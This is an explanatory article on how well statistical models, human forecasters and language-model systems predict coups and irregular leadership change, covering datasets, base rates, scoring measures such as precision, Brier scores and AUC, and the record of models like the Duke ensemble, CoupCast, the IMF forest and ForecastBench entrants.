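# How reliably machine forecasts predict elite defection and irregular leadership change

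## What is forecast and how a forecast is scored

Forecasters of irregular leadership change estimate the chance that a national leader will lose power outside the rules of the state, through a coup, revolt, assassination or pressure to resign. Governments, aid agencies, researchers and traders use these estimates. The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force has paid for statistical models of such removals. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) studied the 2025 coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and the failed attempt in Benin, drawing on the research behind its data tool, Africa Transition Insights. Users generally want to know whether and when a leader will fall, and which insiders will defect.

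Forecasts come from statistical models fitted to past coups, people with a good record of estimating probabilities, betting markets and, more recently, language models that search the news and estimate a probability. Defenders of the statistical models say the models rank countries well by risk. Others expect human or AI judgement to improve on that ranking. Sceptics reply that people who plan to betray a ruler hide it from everyone, including forecasters.

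Predicting which country will have an irregular leadership change, when it will happen and who will carry it out requires different evidence for each question. UNDP sorts the causes of a coup into structural root factors, proximate dynamics and immediate triggers. A root factor such as poverty can mark a country as risky for decades, so it cannot show in which month a coup will happen. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) note in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* that variables in their data that hardly change within a country cannot predict the timing of events there. A trigger such as a disputed election does not identify which officer will act on it.

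### Coups, irregular changes and defections

Much coup research uses the definition that Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, settled on after comparing fourteen earlier sources. A coup is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive, and it succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days. (The week is somewhat arbitrary, as they admit.)

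Under this definition, the attempt must be overt, so plots and rumours do not count. For example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in October 2000, but this was not a coup attempt. Plots are excluded partly because governments have a motive to invent them to justify repression. The perpetrators must belong to the state, which excludes rebel offensives, street protests and foreign invasions such as the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979. The 1953 coup in Iran counts because Iranians carried it out, with the CIA in a supporting role. The target must be the sitting executive, so rulers who seize extra powers have not staged a coup in this sense, even if newspapers call it one.

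Irregular leadership change is a broader idea that concerns the outcome rather than the method. It comes from Archigos, a dataset of the people who effectively ruled each independent state. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza call a leader's exit irregular when it breaks the country's explicit rules or established conventions, and they code entries in a similar way. Beger and colleagues count a month as containing an irregular leadership change if a leader entered or left office irregularly. Direct removal by a foreign state is a separate category.

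Elite defection is harder to count. A senior official, an officer or an ally of the ruler defects by withdrawing support, whether by joining a plot, refusing orders, changing sides or fleeing. Powell and Thyne's list gives the country, date and outcome of each coup, and Archigos covers only leaders. Neither records defections such as a minister fleeing the country, so neither can be used to calculate a base rate for defection.

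The three events often do not all happen together. They did in Mali in March 2012, as they do in the popular picture of a coup. Soldiers under Amadou Sanogo took the presidential palace and drove President Touré into hiding.

- In Senegal in 1962 Prime Minister Mamadou Dia led a coup attempt that failed because he could not win support across the military. That is a coup attempt with few defectors.
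- In the Soviet Union in 1991 the defectors were about as senior as defectors can be, the vice-president and the head of the KGB among them. They deposed Gorbachev for three days, which falls short of the seven-day rule.
- In Argentina in 1959 military pressure forced out President Frondizi's cabinet and left Frondizi in office. In Thailand in 2008, amid huge protests, General Anupong bluntly advised Prime Minister Somchai to step down, which was legal. Powell and Thyne count neither as a coup attempt, though on both occasions the army had plainly withdrawn some of its support.
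- In South Korea in 1960 protests led to President Rhee's resignation without any attempt from inside the government to seize power. Romania's prime minister, Emil Boc, resigned under protest over austerity in early 2012, and Archigos treats that as an irregular exit too. Many Romanians might have called it ordinary politics, which gives an idea of how broad the category is.

Beger and colleagues found that 15 of the 16 successful coups on Powell and Thyne's list between March 2001 and December 2013 also count as irregular leadership changes. The exception is Togo in 2005, where the president died and the army installed his son ahead of the lawful successor; Archigos does not classify the son's entry as irregular. (A table in Beger and colleagues' appendix, which counts by country-month, has 16 of 17.) But there were 40 irregular exits in the same period, so coups were only a little over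 a third of them. Beger and colleagues attribute 35% of the cases to classic military coups and 38% to mass protest, with armed revolts and coups by civilians making up most of the rest.

The wider category, irregular leadership change, excludes failed coups because they don't change the leader. Of the 62 country-months in the appendix table with a coup attempt, an irregular leadership change or both, only 16 have both. One forecaster could be excellent at predicting coup attempts and another at predicting irregular leadership changes, and they could still give a government different lists of countries to watch.

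The mix has probably also shifted over time. In the Archigos records up to 2004, Goemans and colleagues found 256 leaders removed by their own military and 28 removed by popular protest, all without foreign support. A model trained on the long record will learn mostly about military removals.

### How often these events happen

A base rate is the frequency of an event across all cases, before one knows anything about a particular case. Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, or about seven and a half a year, and about half of them (227) succeeded. Attempts were much rarer in the 2010s. According to Predictive Heuristics, the website where Andreas Beger and Michael Ward published coup forecasts for 2020, 18 country-years from 2010 to 2019 had at least one attempt (1.2% of the total) and 10 had a successful coup (0.7%).

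The rate has risen again since 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 failed and successful attempts worldwide since 1950. After the failed coup in Benin in December 2025, the Council counted eleven successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020, including palace coups. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports two coups and one foiled attempt within eight weeks. The latest addition to Powell and Thyne's list is an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

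Eleven successful takeovers in six years is nearly two a year, or a little over 1% of the world's countries annually. If about half of all attempts still fail, as they did before 2010, then roughly 2% of countries now have an attempt in a given year. This estimate is rough because not all eleven takeovers meet Powell and Thyne's definition and the count covers only Africa.

Whether a forecast probability is high depends on whether it covers a leader's whole time in office or one country in a single year. In Archigos, 577 of 3,025 spells in office (19%) ended irregularly. In the data that Beger and colleagues used, the chance of any irregular change in a given country in a given year was under 2%. A forecast of 15% is therefore slightly below the historical rate for a spell in office but more than seven times the rate for a country in a single year.

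Coup counts also vary by dataset. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Using Powell and Thyne's data, the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024, about half the Cline figure for realized coups. The Cline list starts five years earlier, but most of the gap must come from its looser inclusion rules, which admit, for instance, conspiracies and some coups by rulers against their own institutions.

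Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 doubtful events from older lists and rejected about 810. They could find no evidence for 171 of these, another 167 involved no overt attempt to take power, and 153 were insurgent fighting. The Cline Center later reviewed the rejected events and added 66 to its own list. It also reclassified a December 2022 event in Brazil from attempted coup to conspiracy. In February 2026 it issued a corrected version to remove the label "conspiracy" from one event, whose identifier contains the date of the Guinea-Bissau coup.

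Version 4.1 of Archigos stops at the end of 2015, so anyone who wants to use it to score a recent forecast of irregular leadership change must code the later years. Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions to their data.

### Scoring a forecast

In a hypothetical world of 160 countries, two have a coup attempt in a given year. This base rate of 1.25% is close to the real one for the 2010s. A model flags 20 countries as high risk, including one of the two that have an attempt.

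| | Coup attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 139 | 140 |
| Total | 2 | 158 | 160 |

Recall, the share of events that had an alarm, is 1 of 2, or 50%. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, is 1 of 20, or 5%. Accuracy, the share of all 160 calls that were correct, is (1 + 139) / 160, or 87.5%.

If coups occur in 2 of 160 countries, a forecaster who never predicts one is right about the other 158, or 98.75%, but has no skill. Accuracy is therefore close to worthless for judging forecasts of rare events. At one setting, Beger and colleagues' Duke University ensemble was 98.8% accurate, but never predicting an event would have been 99.8% accurate.

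At a precision of 5%, a flagged country in this example is four times as likely to have an attempt as a country picked at random. One in twenty flags is a hit, whereas twenty flags placed at random would catch, on average, a quarter of one attempt. Whether that precision is high enough depends on how the forecast is used. It may be ample for deciding which embassies should review their evacuation plans but far too low for deciding whether to cut off aid.

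Precision and recall also depend on how many countries are flagged. Suppose a model ranks all 160 countries, and the two that go on to have attempts are 12th and 50th. Flagging the top 12 gives a precision of 8.3% and a recall of 50%. Flagging the top 50 in the same ranking raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 4%. If a forecaster reports only one of the two numbers, it is sensible to ask for the other.

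**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten of the country-years given a 10% probability should have an attempt. If the model gives each of the 20 flagged countries a probability of 5%, we should expect one attempt among them on average, so the 19 "false alarms" are not errors.

Checking calibration takes more than one year of forecasts, though. If the 5% is right for all 20 countries and they are independent of one another, there is still a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them has an attempt that year. A single year with no attempts, or with one, is therefore weak evidence about whether the model is calibrated.

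**The Brier score** is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attempt, 0 for none), so lower is better. A 5% forecast adds 0.0025 to the total when nothing happens and 0.9025 when there is an attempt. A forecaster who gives the 20 flagged countries 5% each and the other 140 about 0.7% each scores 0.0121. Giving every country the base rate of 1.25% scores 0.0123, and giving every country zero scores 0.0125.

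These scores are all tiny and nearly equal because almost every case is an easy "no". A Brier score for coups is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a simple baseline on the same cases. It does penalize overconfidence, however. If the forecaster treats the flags as certainties, giving the 20 flagged cases 100% and all others zero, 20 of the 160 forecasts are completely wrong and the score is 0.125, ten times worse than never predicting a coup.

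**Discrimination** is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to cases where the event occurs than to cases where it doesn't. It is separate from calibration. The forecaster who gives every country 1.25% is perfectly calibrated in this example but has no discrimination, because Mali gets the same probability as Norway. Multiplying all of a model's probabilities by ten would ruin its calibration but wouldn't affect its discrimination, because the countries would stay in the same order.

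The usual measure of discrimination is AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event scores above a randomly chosen non-event. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two coup countries ranked 12th and 50th, so the first is above 147 of the 158 countries without an attempt and the second is above 110. The coup country therefore ranks higher in 257 of the 316 possible pairs, which gives an AUC-ROC of 0.81.

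The same model has an AUC-ROC of 0.81 and a precision of 5%. The first figure looks impressive because most of the pairs it is based on compare a country in trouble with a stable one, and these are easy to rank. Adding 140 more safe countries to the bottom of the ranking raises AUC-ROC to 0.90 without providing any new information about the countries at risk.

This kind of padding does not raise AUC-PR, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. One standard way to compute it is to average the precision at each event's rank. Here precision is 1/12 at the first event and 2/50 at the second, which average to 0.062, and the 140 extra safe countries would not change that. Guessing scores roughly the base rate, 0.0125, so 0.062 is about five times better than chance but far below a perfect score of 1.

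Real models show the same split between AUC-ROC and AUC-PR. For any coup attempt in 2010–2019, Predictive Heuristics reports an AUC-ROC of 0.81 and an AUC-PR of 0.047, compared with an AUC-PR of 0.012 for guessing. Those figures come from a back-test, which uses past events held out when the model was fitted. An advance forecast, recorded before anyone knows the outcome, is a stricter test because nobody can adjust the model, even unconsciously, to results they have already seen.

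The choice of dataset affects all of these measures. If a second team of coders counts an ambiguous episode in one of the flagged countries as a coup attempt, the example has three attempts instead of two, and the model flagged two of them. Precision rises from 5% to 10% and recall from 50% to 67%, even though the forecasts haven't changed.

The example so far covers only which country is at risk. Forecasting when an attempt will happen changes the unit to the country-month, and the example has 1,920 of these, still with two attempts. If the model flags the same 20 countries all year, it raises 240 monthly alarms, of which one is correct, and precision falls from 5% to 0.4%. Forecasting who will defect also requires choosing among the ministers and commanders of each flagged country. A false alarm then wrongly identifies a named person as a likely defector, and there is no base rate to start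 from.

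## The case for statistical models of coup risk

Coups keep happening in the same countries. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that 97 countries had at least one successful or failed coup between 1950 and September 2023. About four-fifths of them had more than one, and nearly 92% of the coups took place under autocratic governments. Defenders of statistical models argue that countries prone to coups differ from the rest in measurable ways, such as poverty and type of government, so a formula that combines those measurements can rank countries by risk without inside knowledge of any plot.

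### The Task Force model

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents a model, built for the Political Instability Task Force, that forecasts the onset of instability two years ahead. Instability here means civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes". Most adverse regime changes are sharp moves from democracy towards autocracy. A military coup against an elected government therefore usually counts, but a coup that replaces one general with another usually doesn't, because the institutions stay much the same.

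Onsets like these are rare, at about 1.9% of country-years between 1955 and 2003, so the team used the case-control method that medical researchers use for uncommon diseases. They matched each of 117 onsets with three randomly chosen countries from the same region and year that had stayed stable. For an African country where a crisis began in 1969, for example, the controls were three African countries that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971. The team then compared all four countries using data from 1967.

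The matching makes the test harder in one respect, because it excludes easy comparisons such as Mali with Norway. It also makes the test easier, because a control country had to stay stable for at least four more years, which excludes borderline countries that became unstable a little later.

After trying a long list of candidates, the team kept four variables. (The odds below are the chance that instability begins divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

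- Type of government, in five categories. Partial democracies with "factionalism", meaning uncompromising competition between polarised blocs, had about 37 times the odds of full autocracies. Thailand before its 2006 coup is one of the team's examples. Full democracies did not differ significantly from full autocracies.
- Infant mortality. A country at the 75th percentile had nearly seven times the odds of one at the 25th.
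- Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states. This multiplied the odds by 22, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 142.
- State-led discrimination against a minority, which roughly doubled the odds.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coding of factionalism partly reflects political violence, so the model might be predicting violence from violence. When Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding direct measures of unrest and protest, the effect of regime type hardly changed.

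The model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases. For adverse regime changes, the category closest to coups, both figures were about 88%. Using neural networks did not substantially improve accuracy, nor did adding variables for ethnic diversity, inequality, inflation or oil exports.

In a further test, closer to real forecasting, the team fitted the model only to data available by 1994, ranked every country by risk for 1995, then added a year of data and repeated the process through 2004. Of the 21 onsets in that decade, 18 were in countries the model had placed in the top fifth for risk, including 14 in the top tenth. But another 233 country-years in the top fifth stayed stable, so precision was about 7% (18 of 251), roughly four times the base rate.

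That 7% is a more realistic guide than the same work's finding that 87% of the country-years in the highest tenth went on to instability. The 87% comes from the case-control samples, where a quarter of all cases are onsets by design, compared with fewer than one in fifty in the real world.

The imaginary analyst also had an advantage that a real one would have lacked, because the team had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003. Only the coefficients were out of sample. However, four of the 21 onsets entered the data after the team had settled on the model, and three of those were in the top fifth. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

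The model predicts almost as well from old data as from new, as one would expect of one that measures lasting conditions. Accuracy was still 75% with data from four years before the onset instead of two, and only slightly higher with data from one year before than from two. Almost half of the countries that enter the top tenth of predicted risk have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% do within ten. The model is useful to an aid agency planning for the decade, but of little help to an embassy trying to anticipate the next month.

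### The Duke ensemble

Beger and colleagues at Duke University tried to forecast timing as well. Their data cover 45 irregular leadership changes between March 2001 and March 2014. They observed up to 168 countries monthly, which gave about 26,000 country-months, of which 0.17% contain an event. They used yearly statistics such as GDP and monthly counts of political events, such as protests against the government, that software extracts from news reports.

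A country that has gone decades without an irregular change may be practically immune, like Sweden, or may just have been lucky. Ordinary duration models, which estimate the time until an event, treat every country as at risk. The Duke team instead used a split-population model, which has one equation for whether a country is at risk at all and another for how long an at-risk country will go until its next irregular change.

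Let π be the probability that a country is immune. For a country at risk, let f(t) be the probability density of an event at time t, and S(t) the probability that no event has occurred by time t. A spell that ended in an irregular change contributes (1 − π) × f(t) to the likelihood, since the country must have been at risk. A spell that is still running contributes π + (1 − π) × S(t), since the country is either immune, or at risk but has not yet had an event. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed spells most likely.

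The forecast for a given month then multiplies two numbers:

conditional hazard = unconditional hazard × probability of being at risk

The unconditional hazard is the chance of an event this month in an at-risk country that has gone this long without one. Suppose that it is 2% for Mali, and that Mali has a 90% chance of being at risk. The forecast is 1.8%. For a country with the same hazard but only a 1% chance of being at risk, the forecast is 0.02%. (These numbers are invented.)

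The team put slow-moving variables such as GDP per capita into the risk equation and fast-moving ones such as protests into the timing equation. In one of their models, Thailand's probability of being at risk stays at 1, so every change in its forecast comes from the timing equation.

A barracks coup and a mass uprising have different causes, so the team fitted seven small models rather than one large one. The models cover leader characteristics, public discontent, global instability (loosely based on the Task Force model), protest, contagion from other countries, internal conflict and finance. In the contagion model, for instance, the risk equation includes state repression, acts of resistance, population and the closeness of elections, and the timing equation includes resistance and repression in nearby countries. In the finance model, timing depends on inflation and foreign reserves.

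The team fitted all seven models to data up to December 2009, then weighted them using data from January 2010 to April 2012. The final forecast is the weighted average of the seven. A model gets more weight if it predicted the later period well and its predictions do not duplicate those of the others. This method, ensemble Bayesian model averaging, comes from weather forecasting.

The contagion model received a weight of 0.681 and the internal conflict model 0.290, which left about 0.03 for the other five combined, so the ensemble relied almost entirely on two of its seven models. The public discontent model received only 0.007, although it had ranked country-months almost as well as the contagion model in the weighting period (AUC-ROC of 0.832 against 0.839). The choice of period probably also strongly favored the contagion model, because it contains only about a dozen irregular changes,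 among them the Arab Spring removals of Ben Ali, Mubarak, Gaddafi and Saleh.

The team tested the ensemble on data from May 2012 to March 2014, none of which had been used for fitting or weighting. The data contained 8 country-months with an irregular change and 3,764 without. The ensemble's AUC-ROC was 0.839, which is a good score, but eight events are too few to estimate it precisely. By a standard approximation, the standard error is about 0.09, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.67 or close to 1.

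The monthly alarms were much less impressive. At the chosen threshold, recall was 25% and precision 7.4%, which works out to 27 alarms, two of them correct, and six of the eight events missed. Accuracy was 99.2%, again lower than a forecast of no events would have scored. The threshold was also the one that best balanced precision and recall in the test months themselves, so a forecaster who had to set it in advance would probably have done somewhat worse.

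An alarm that comes a few months early may still be useful, and Beger and colleagues report that precision rises to about 50% if alarms within six months of an irregular change count as correct. They give this figure next to the 25% recall, but the two should not be paired, because their appendix shows that the 50% covers all of 2001–2014, including the months used to fit the models. Over that period the ensemble raised 81 alarms. Four were in the right month and 38 more were within six months of an event, so precision was 52%, but recall was only 9% (4 of 44 events). A lower threshold caught half of the 44 events but also raised 2,199 false alarms, and the six-month allowance increases its precision only from 1% to 4.4%.

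The ensemble did best when it had to predict only the country and year, not the month. The team converted monthly probabilities into yearly ones by calculating the chance of at least one event, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₂). In the test period, the yearly forecasts had an AUC-ROC of 0.959, recall of 50% and precision of 44%, or four correct alarms out of nine. These figures best support the model, though they rest on the same handful of events. The protest model, which had a weight of just 0.006 in the ensemble, beat the ensemble on the yearly test with an AUC-ROC of 0.986.

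Some evidence suggests that the ensemble can predict timing. Its estimate for Ukraine rose tenfold between November 2013 and February 2014, the month President Yanukovych fled. But mass protests had been going on for three months by then, so anyone following the news would also have raised their estimate.

### Decision trees, CoupCast and the IMF model

In a simple regression, each variable raises or lowers the estimated risk at a constant rate unless the modeller specifies otherwise. A decision tree can find thresholds automatically. It divides country-years into two groups at whatever value of whatever variable best separates coups from non-coups, say an income of $2,500 per person, and then divides each group again in the same way. A single deep tree tends to fit the noise in past data as well as the real patterns. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging the results of hundreds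 of trees, each built from a random sample of the cases, with a random selection of variables available at each split.

CoupCast was for some years the best-known forecast of this type. Curtis Bell developed it at One Earth Future, a non-profit, and it estimated the chance of a coup against each of the world's national leaders every month. In 2019 The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous quantitative forecast of sudden regime change. It used REIGN, a dataset of leaders and elections that held more than 130,000 leader-months by April 2019, according to One Earth Future.

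According to *Predicting Regime Change*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item that draws on a Washington Post report, CoupCast used a third model to combine the outputs of a random forest and a set of regression models. The team trained the regression models on data from 1950–1974 to predict 1975, then added the 1975 predictions to the data and retrained the models to predict 1976, and so on up to the present. Both the random forest and the regression models estimated the logarithm of the probability, which helps to distinguish between very small risks.

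The newsletter reports, without giving scores, that the two parts were about equally good and that the combination was much more accurate. Combining models does not always help. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) reports that averaging a random forest with a lasso regression, which drops weak predictors, made little difference compared with using either one alone.

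CoupCast had only about 600 coups to learn from. A far larger supply does not exist, even on the Cline Center's broad list.

One Earth Future handed CoupCast to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. One Earth Future's executive director had come to doubt that the forecasts could meaningfully affect policy. Forecasting continued for at least a few months. A post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, apparently from June 2022 and excerpted by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, cites CoupCast's estimate for Mali that May. Jonathan Powell, one of the two compilers of the Powell and Thyne coup list, now directs CoupCast from the University of Kentucky. In January 2026, CoupCast's page still announced a relaunch for spring 2025, so the relaunch had apparently not happened by then.

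The IMF model is newer and has a clearer test. Cebotari and colleagues trained it on data from 192 countries from 1970 to 2019, which included 293 successful and failed coups. It uses 55 variables from one year to predict coups in the next. The team compared a random forest with XGBoost, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. They chose the random forest because it ranked country-years better in validation periods between 2010 and 2019, then applied it to 2020–22.

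The AUC-ROC for those three years was 0.878. The 25 countries with the highest estimated risk included nine of the ten that had coups, all except Myanmar. Twenty-five countries picked at random would have included one or two on average. The result is more striking because coups had been declining for decades when the training data end, and the test covers a sudden surge. It may be the best single piece of evidence that measurable conditions identify the countries at risk.

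However, the top-25 result slightly overstates the model's accuracy. The ranking uses each country's average estimate over the three years, and the time since the last coup is one of the strongest predictors. Mali's 2020 coup will have raised its estimates for 2021 and 2022, and therefore its place in the ranking, which is then counted as a success in predicting the 2020 coup. The AUC-ROC should not have this problem if, as appears, it compares each year's estimate with that year's outcome. Outsiders also cannot examine the 16 countries in the top 25 that had no coup, because the team considered their names too sensitive to publish. The result also comes from a back-test done in 2024 and prompted by the 2020–23 surge itself.

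Cebotari and colleagues claim little about the timing of coups. They write that the model captures structural differences between countries more than temporary stresses. They leave out immediate triggers because they consider them largely random. Their example is the dismissal of the head of Niger's presidential guard, reportedly the immediate cause of the July 2023 coup.

More recently, Masunda (2025), in the *Journal of African Union Studies*, proposes using the same method, a random forest, to give African Union members early warning of coups in real time, with data from sources such as World Bank statistics and machine-coded news. Masunda uses Guinea's 2021 coup as an example and argues that the model could have given warning months ahead. But a coup selected after the event can't show how often the same warning signs appear in countries where no coup follows, so the example adds little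 to the IMF result.

### Which predictors recur, and why they are not causes

The three main models differ in what they forecast and how, yet they draw on much the same conditions.

| | Goldstone and colleagues | Beger and colleagues | Cebotari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Infant mortality | GDP per capita, in three of the seven models | Income per capita |
| Type of government | Highest risk in factional partial democracies | Level of autocracy; competitiveness of politics | Higher risk under autocracy, except at the extreme |
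| Past upheaval | No added effect | Months since the last irregular change | Years since the last coup; number of past coups |
| Neighbouring countries | Armed conflict in four or more | Resistance and repression nearby | Recent coups nearby |
| Economic shocks | No added effect | Inflation and reserves, with a tiny weight | Low growth; high food inflation |

In the IMF team's forest, coup risk falls as income rises to about $2,500 per person and as the share of people over 65 rises to 5–6% of the population, but further increases don't lower it. After a coup, the risk drops markedly only after some 23 years without another.

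Goldstone and colleagues found no effect of past upheaval, which seems odd at first. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) also uses Task Force data, and its only predictors are the years since the last instability, infant mortality and type of government. In *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, an undated LSE student project, a coup in the past five years is associated with a predicted risk about ten percentage points higher.

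The likely explanation is that the Task Force team merged events less than five years apart into a single episode, so a second coup soon after the first did not count as a new onset.

These variables can predict coups without causing them. Infant mortality is the clearest example. Officers do not join plots because of it, but it is a convenient measure of poverty and weak public services, which is enough for ranking countries. A vaccination campaign could therefore lower a country's risk score without making its army more loyal.

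Sometimes the danger of a coup may come before the predictor. Cebotari and colleagues find that army recruitment rises at least two years before coups, possibly because of internal conflict or because a ruler who already feels threatened is coup-proofing. Forecasters can use the rise as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a ruler who stopped recruiting would be safer. They also find that increases in military spending are associated with a lower risk of a coup. The money may pay for special guard units around the leader or keep soldiers content, and the forest model can't distinguish between these explanations.

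Coups in neighbouring countries raise a similar difficulty. About 65% of the coups in the IMF paper followed another coup in an adjacent country within five years. One coup may encourage the next, or the countries may face the same insurgency and food prices. A forecaster can use the pattern without knowing which explanation is right, but a government deciding whether to reverse a coup next door before it spreads needs to know.

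Some of the estimates make little sense as explanations. In the Duke leader model, rulers who came to power irregularly appear less likely to be at risk of irregular removal, and so do rulers installed by foreign powers. Beger and colleagues attribute the second finding to a few mostly US-backed rulers, such as Hamid Karzai of Afghanistan. Most of the coefficients in their risk equations are not statistically significant, which they accept because they judge a variable mainly by whether it improves the forecast. The LSE project likewise finds that stronger judicial limits on the executive are associated with a higher risk of a coup, but this does not show that weakening the courts would reduce the risk.

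Modellers do not always separate prediction from causation. Cebotari and colleagues warn that their results are not causal, but they conclude that stronger economic policy and continued support from international lenders would help to prevent coups. Goldstone and colleagues suggest that reforming political institutions may offer more hope than trying to change a country's income or terrain. Either suggestion may well be right, but testing it would take evidence on how coup risk changes when a government changes its policies or institutions, which a ranking of countries does not provide.

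## The case for judgement by people and language models

Someone who follows the news can take account of the triggers that the IMF team left out of its model. An analyst who heard in July 2023 that Niger's president was about to dismiss the head of his guard could have considered what the man stood to lose and raised the estimated risk of a coup the same day. A model built on yearly data could not have done so. The main argument for judgement over a fixed list of indicators is that no dataset includes some of the best evidence about a coup, which is specific to one country and one week.

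The argument holds only if people or language models turn such evidence into accurate probabilities, and the first large study of the question suggested that people mostly don't.

### The human record

Over about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 estimates of the chances of political and economic developments from 284 people who made a living from political commentary or advice. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who relied on one big theory, but worse than formal statistical models.

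The Good Judgment Project produced more encouraging results. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran it as an entry in a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events, updated their estimates as often as they liked, and received Brier scores. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training, to measure the effects of teamwork and training.

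Less than an hour of training, including advice to start from a base rate, reduced errors by roughly a tenth, and teams forecast better than people working alone. *Not So Fast* (July 2026), published by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, describes these findings as the strongest evidence from randomised trials on the question. Selection mattered too. Each year the project named about the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", and they stayed well ahead the following year, which luck alone would not explain.

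Frequent updating also seems to matter. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that the most important predictors of accuracy included how many forecasts people made on each question and how long they spent deliberating. That fits the case for following a country daily, although keen forecasters may be more accurate for other reasons. Governments have taken up this approach through Britain's forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which advises the US government.

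These studies mainly compared people with other people. To show that judgement improves on a statistical model, researchers have to give people the model's output and see what they add. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition did this for geopolitical questions, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reuses some of its data. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues reported in 2023 that skilled forecasters who saw machine forecasts did better than those who saw only historical data. So Tetlock's experts may have done worse than simple rules partly because they weren't using those rules.

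### How a language-model forecaster works

A language model on its own has no information about events after its training data end. To forecast an event such as Mali's ruler losing power irregularly before 31 March, a language-model forecaster therefore combines the model with software that searches for news and calls the model many times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) outlines one such system, from the company Cassi AI.

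1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and search queries. It might ask whether soldiers have gone unpaid, whether the ruler has recently moved any commanders, and how often rulers of Mali have fallen.
2. It searches for up-to-date material. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave each model 30 news articles per question, going back up to 60 days and shortened to a few sentences each.
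3. It filters the results for relevance and recency, so that a report on Mali's 2020 coup doesn't pass for news.
4. Several models each make a forecast. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and bots, has its own bots write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in "no" and a scenario that ends in "yes". Its instructions remind them to put extra weight on the status quo. Each bot does this five times.
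5. The system combines the answers. In Cassi's system another language model reads the reasoning and produces the final probability. Many others take the median.

If five runs of a language model put the chance of a coup at 3%, 4%, 4%, 6% and 20%, the median is 4% and the mean is 7.4%. The median limits the effect of an outlier, but the outlier might come from the only run that found the relevant report.

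Some builders also stop their systems from giving very low or very high probabilities, because one confident mistake can badly hurt a tournament score. This would work badly for coups. At a base rate of 2% a year, the chance of a coup in an average country-month is under 0.2%, so a floor of 1% would make it look about six times as high.

Asking a model to forecast by telling a story can make it less accurate. Lu had models write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it has happened. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, and most of the other models also did worse. Weighing a general's motives differs from writing fiction, but a vivid account of why he might rebel is also a kind of story, and a model can write one about almost any general.

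The advantage of these systems may come more from fast research than from insight into motives. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he argues that people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis that would take too long, and that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For example, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. If he is right, language models work partly by applying base rates to every part of a question, and they differ less from statistical models than it first appears.

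### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026 a widely read Astral Codex Ten blog post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, argued that humans and AI were statistically tied at forecasting. Its evidence included the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, such as whether the US would attack Iran. Humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI system came third.

The Forecasting Research Institute responded with results from ForecastBench, a continuing test it runs. Half of the questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events. Systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above that median, which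 no named system had done before.

Calling the scores "indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than calling them equal. The Institute tested whether each system's score was compatible with equal accuracy and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. These are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but the data are also compatible with a modest lead for either side.

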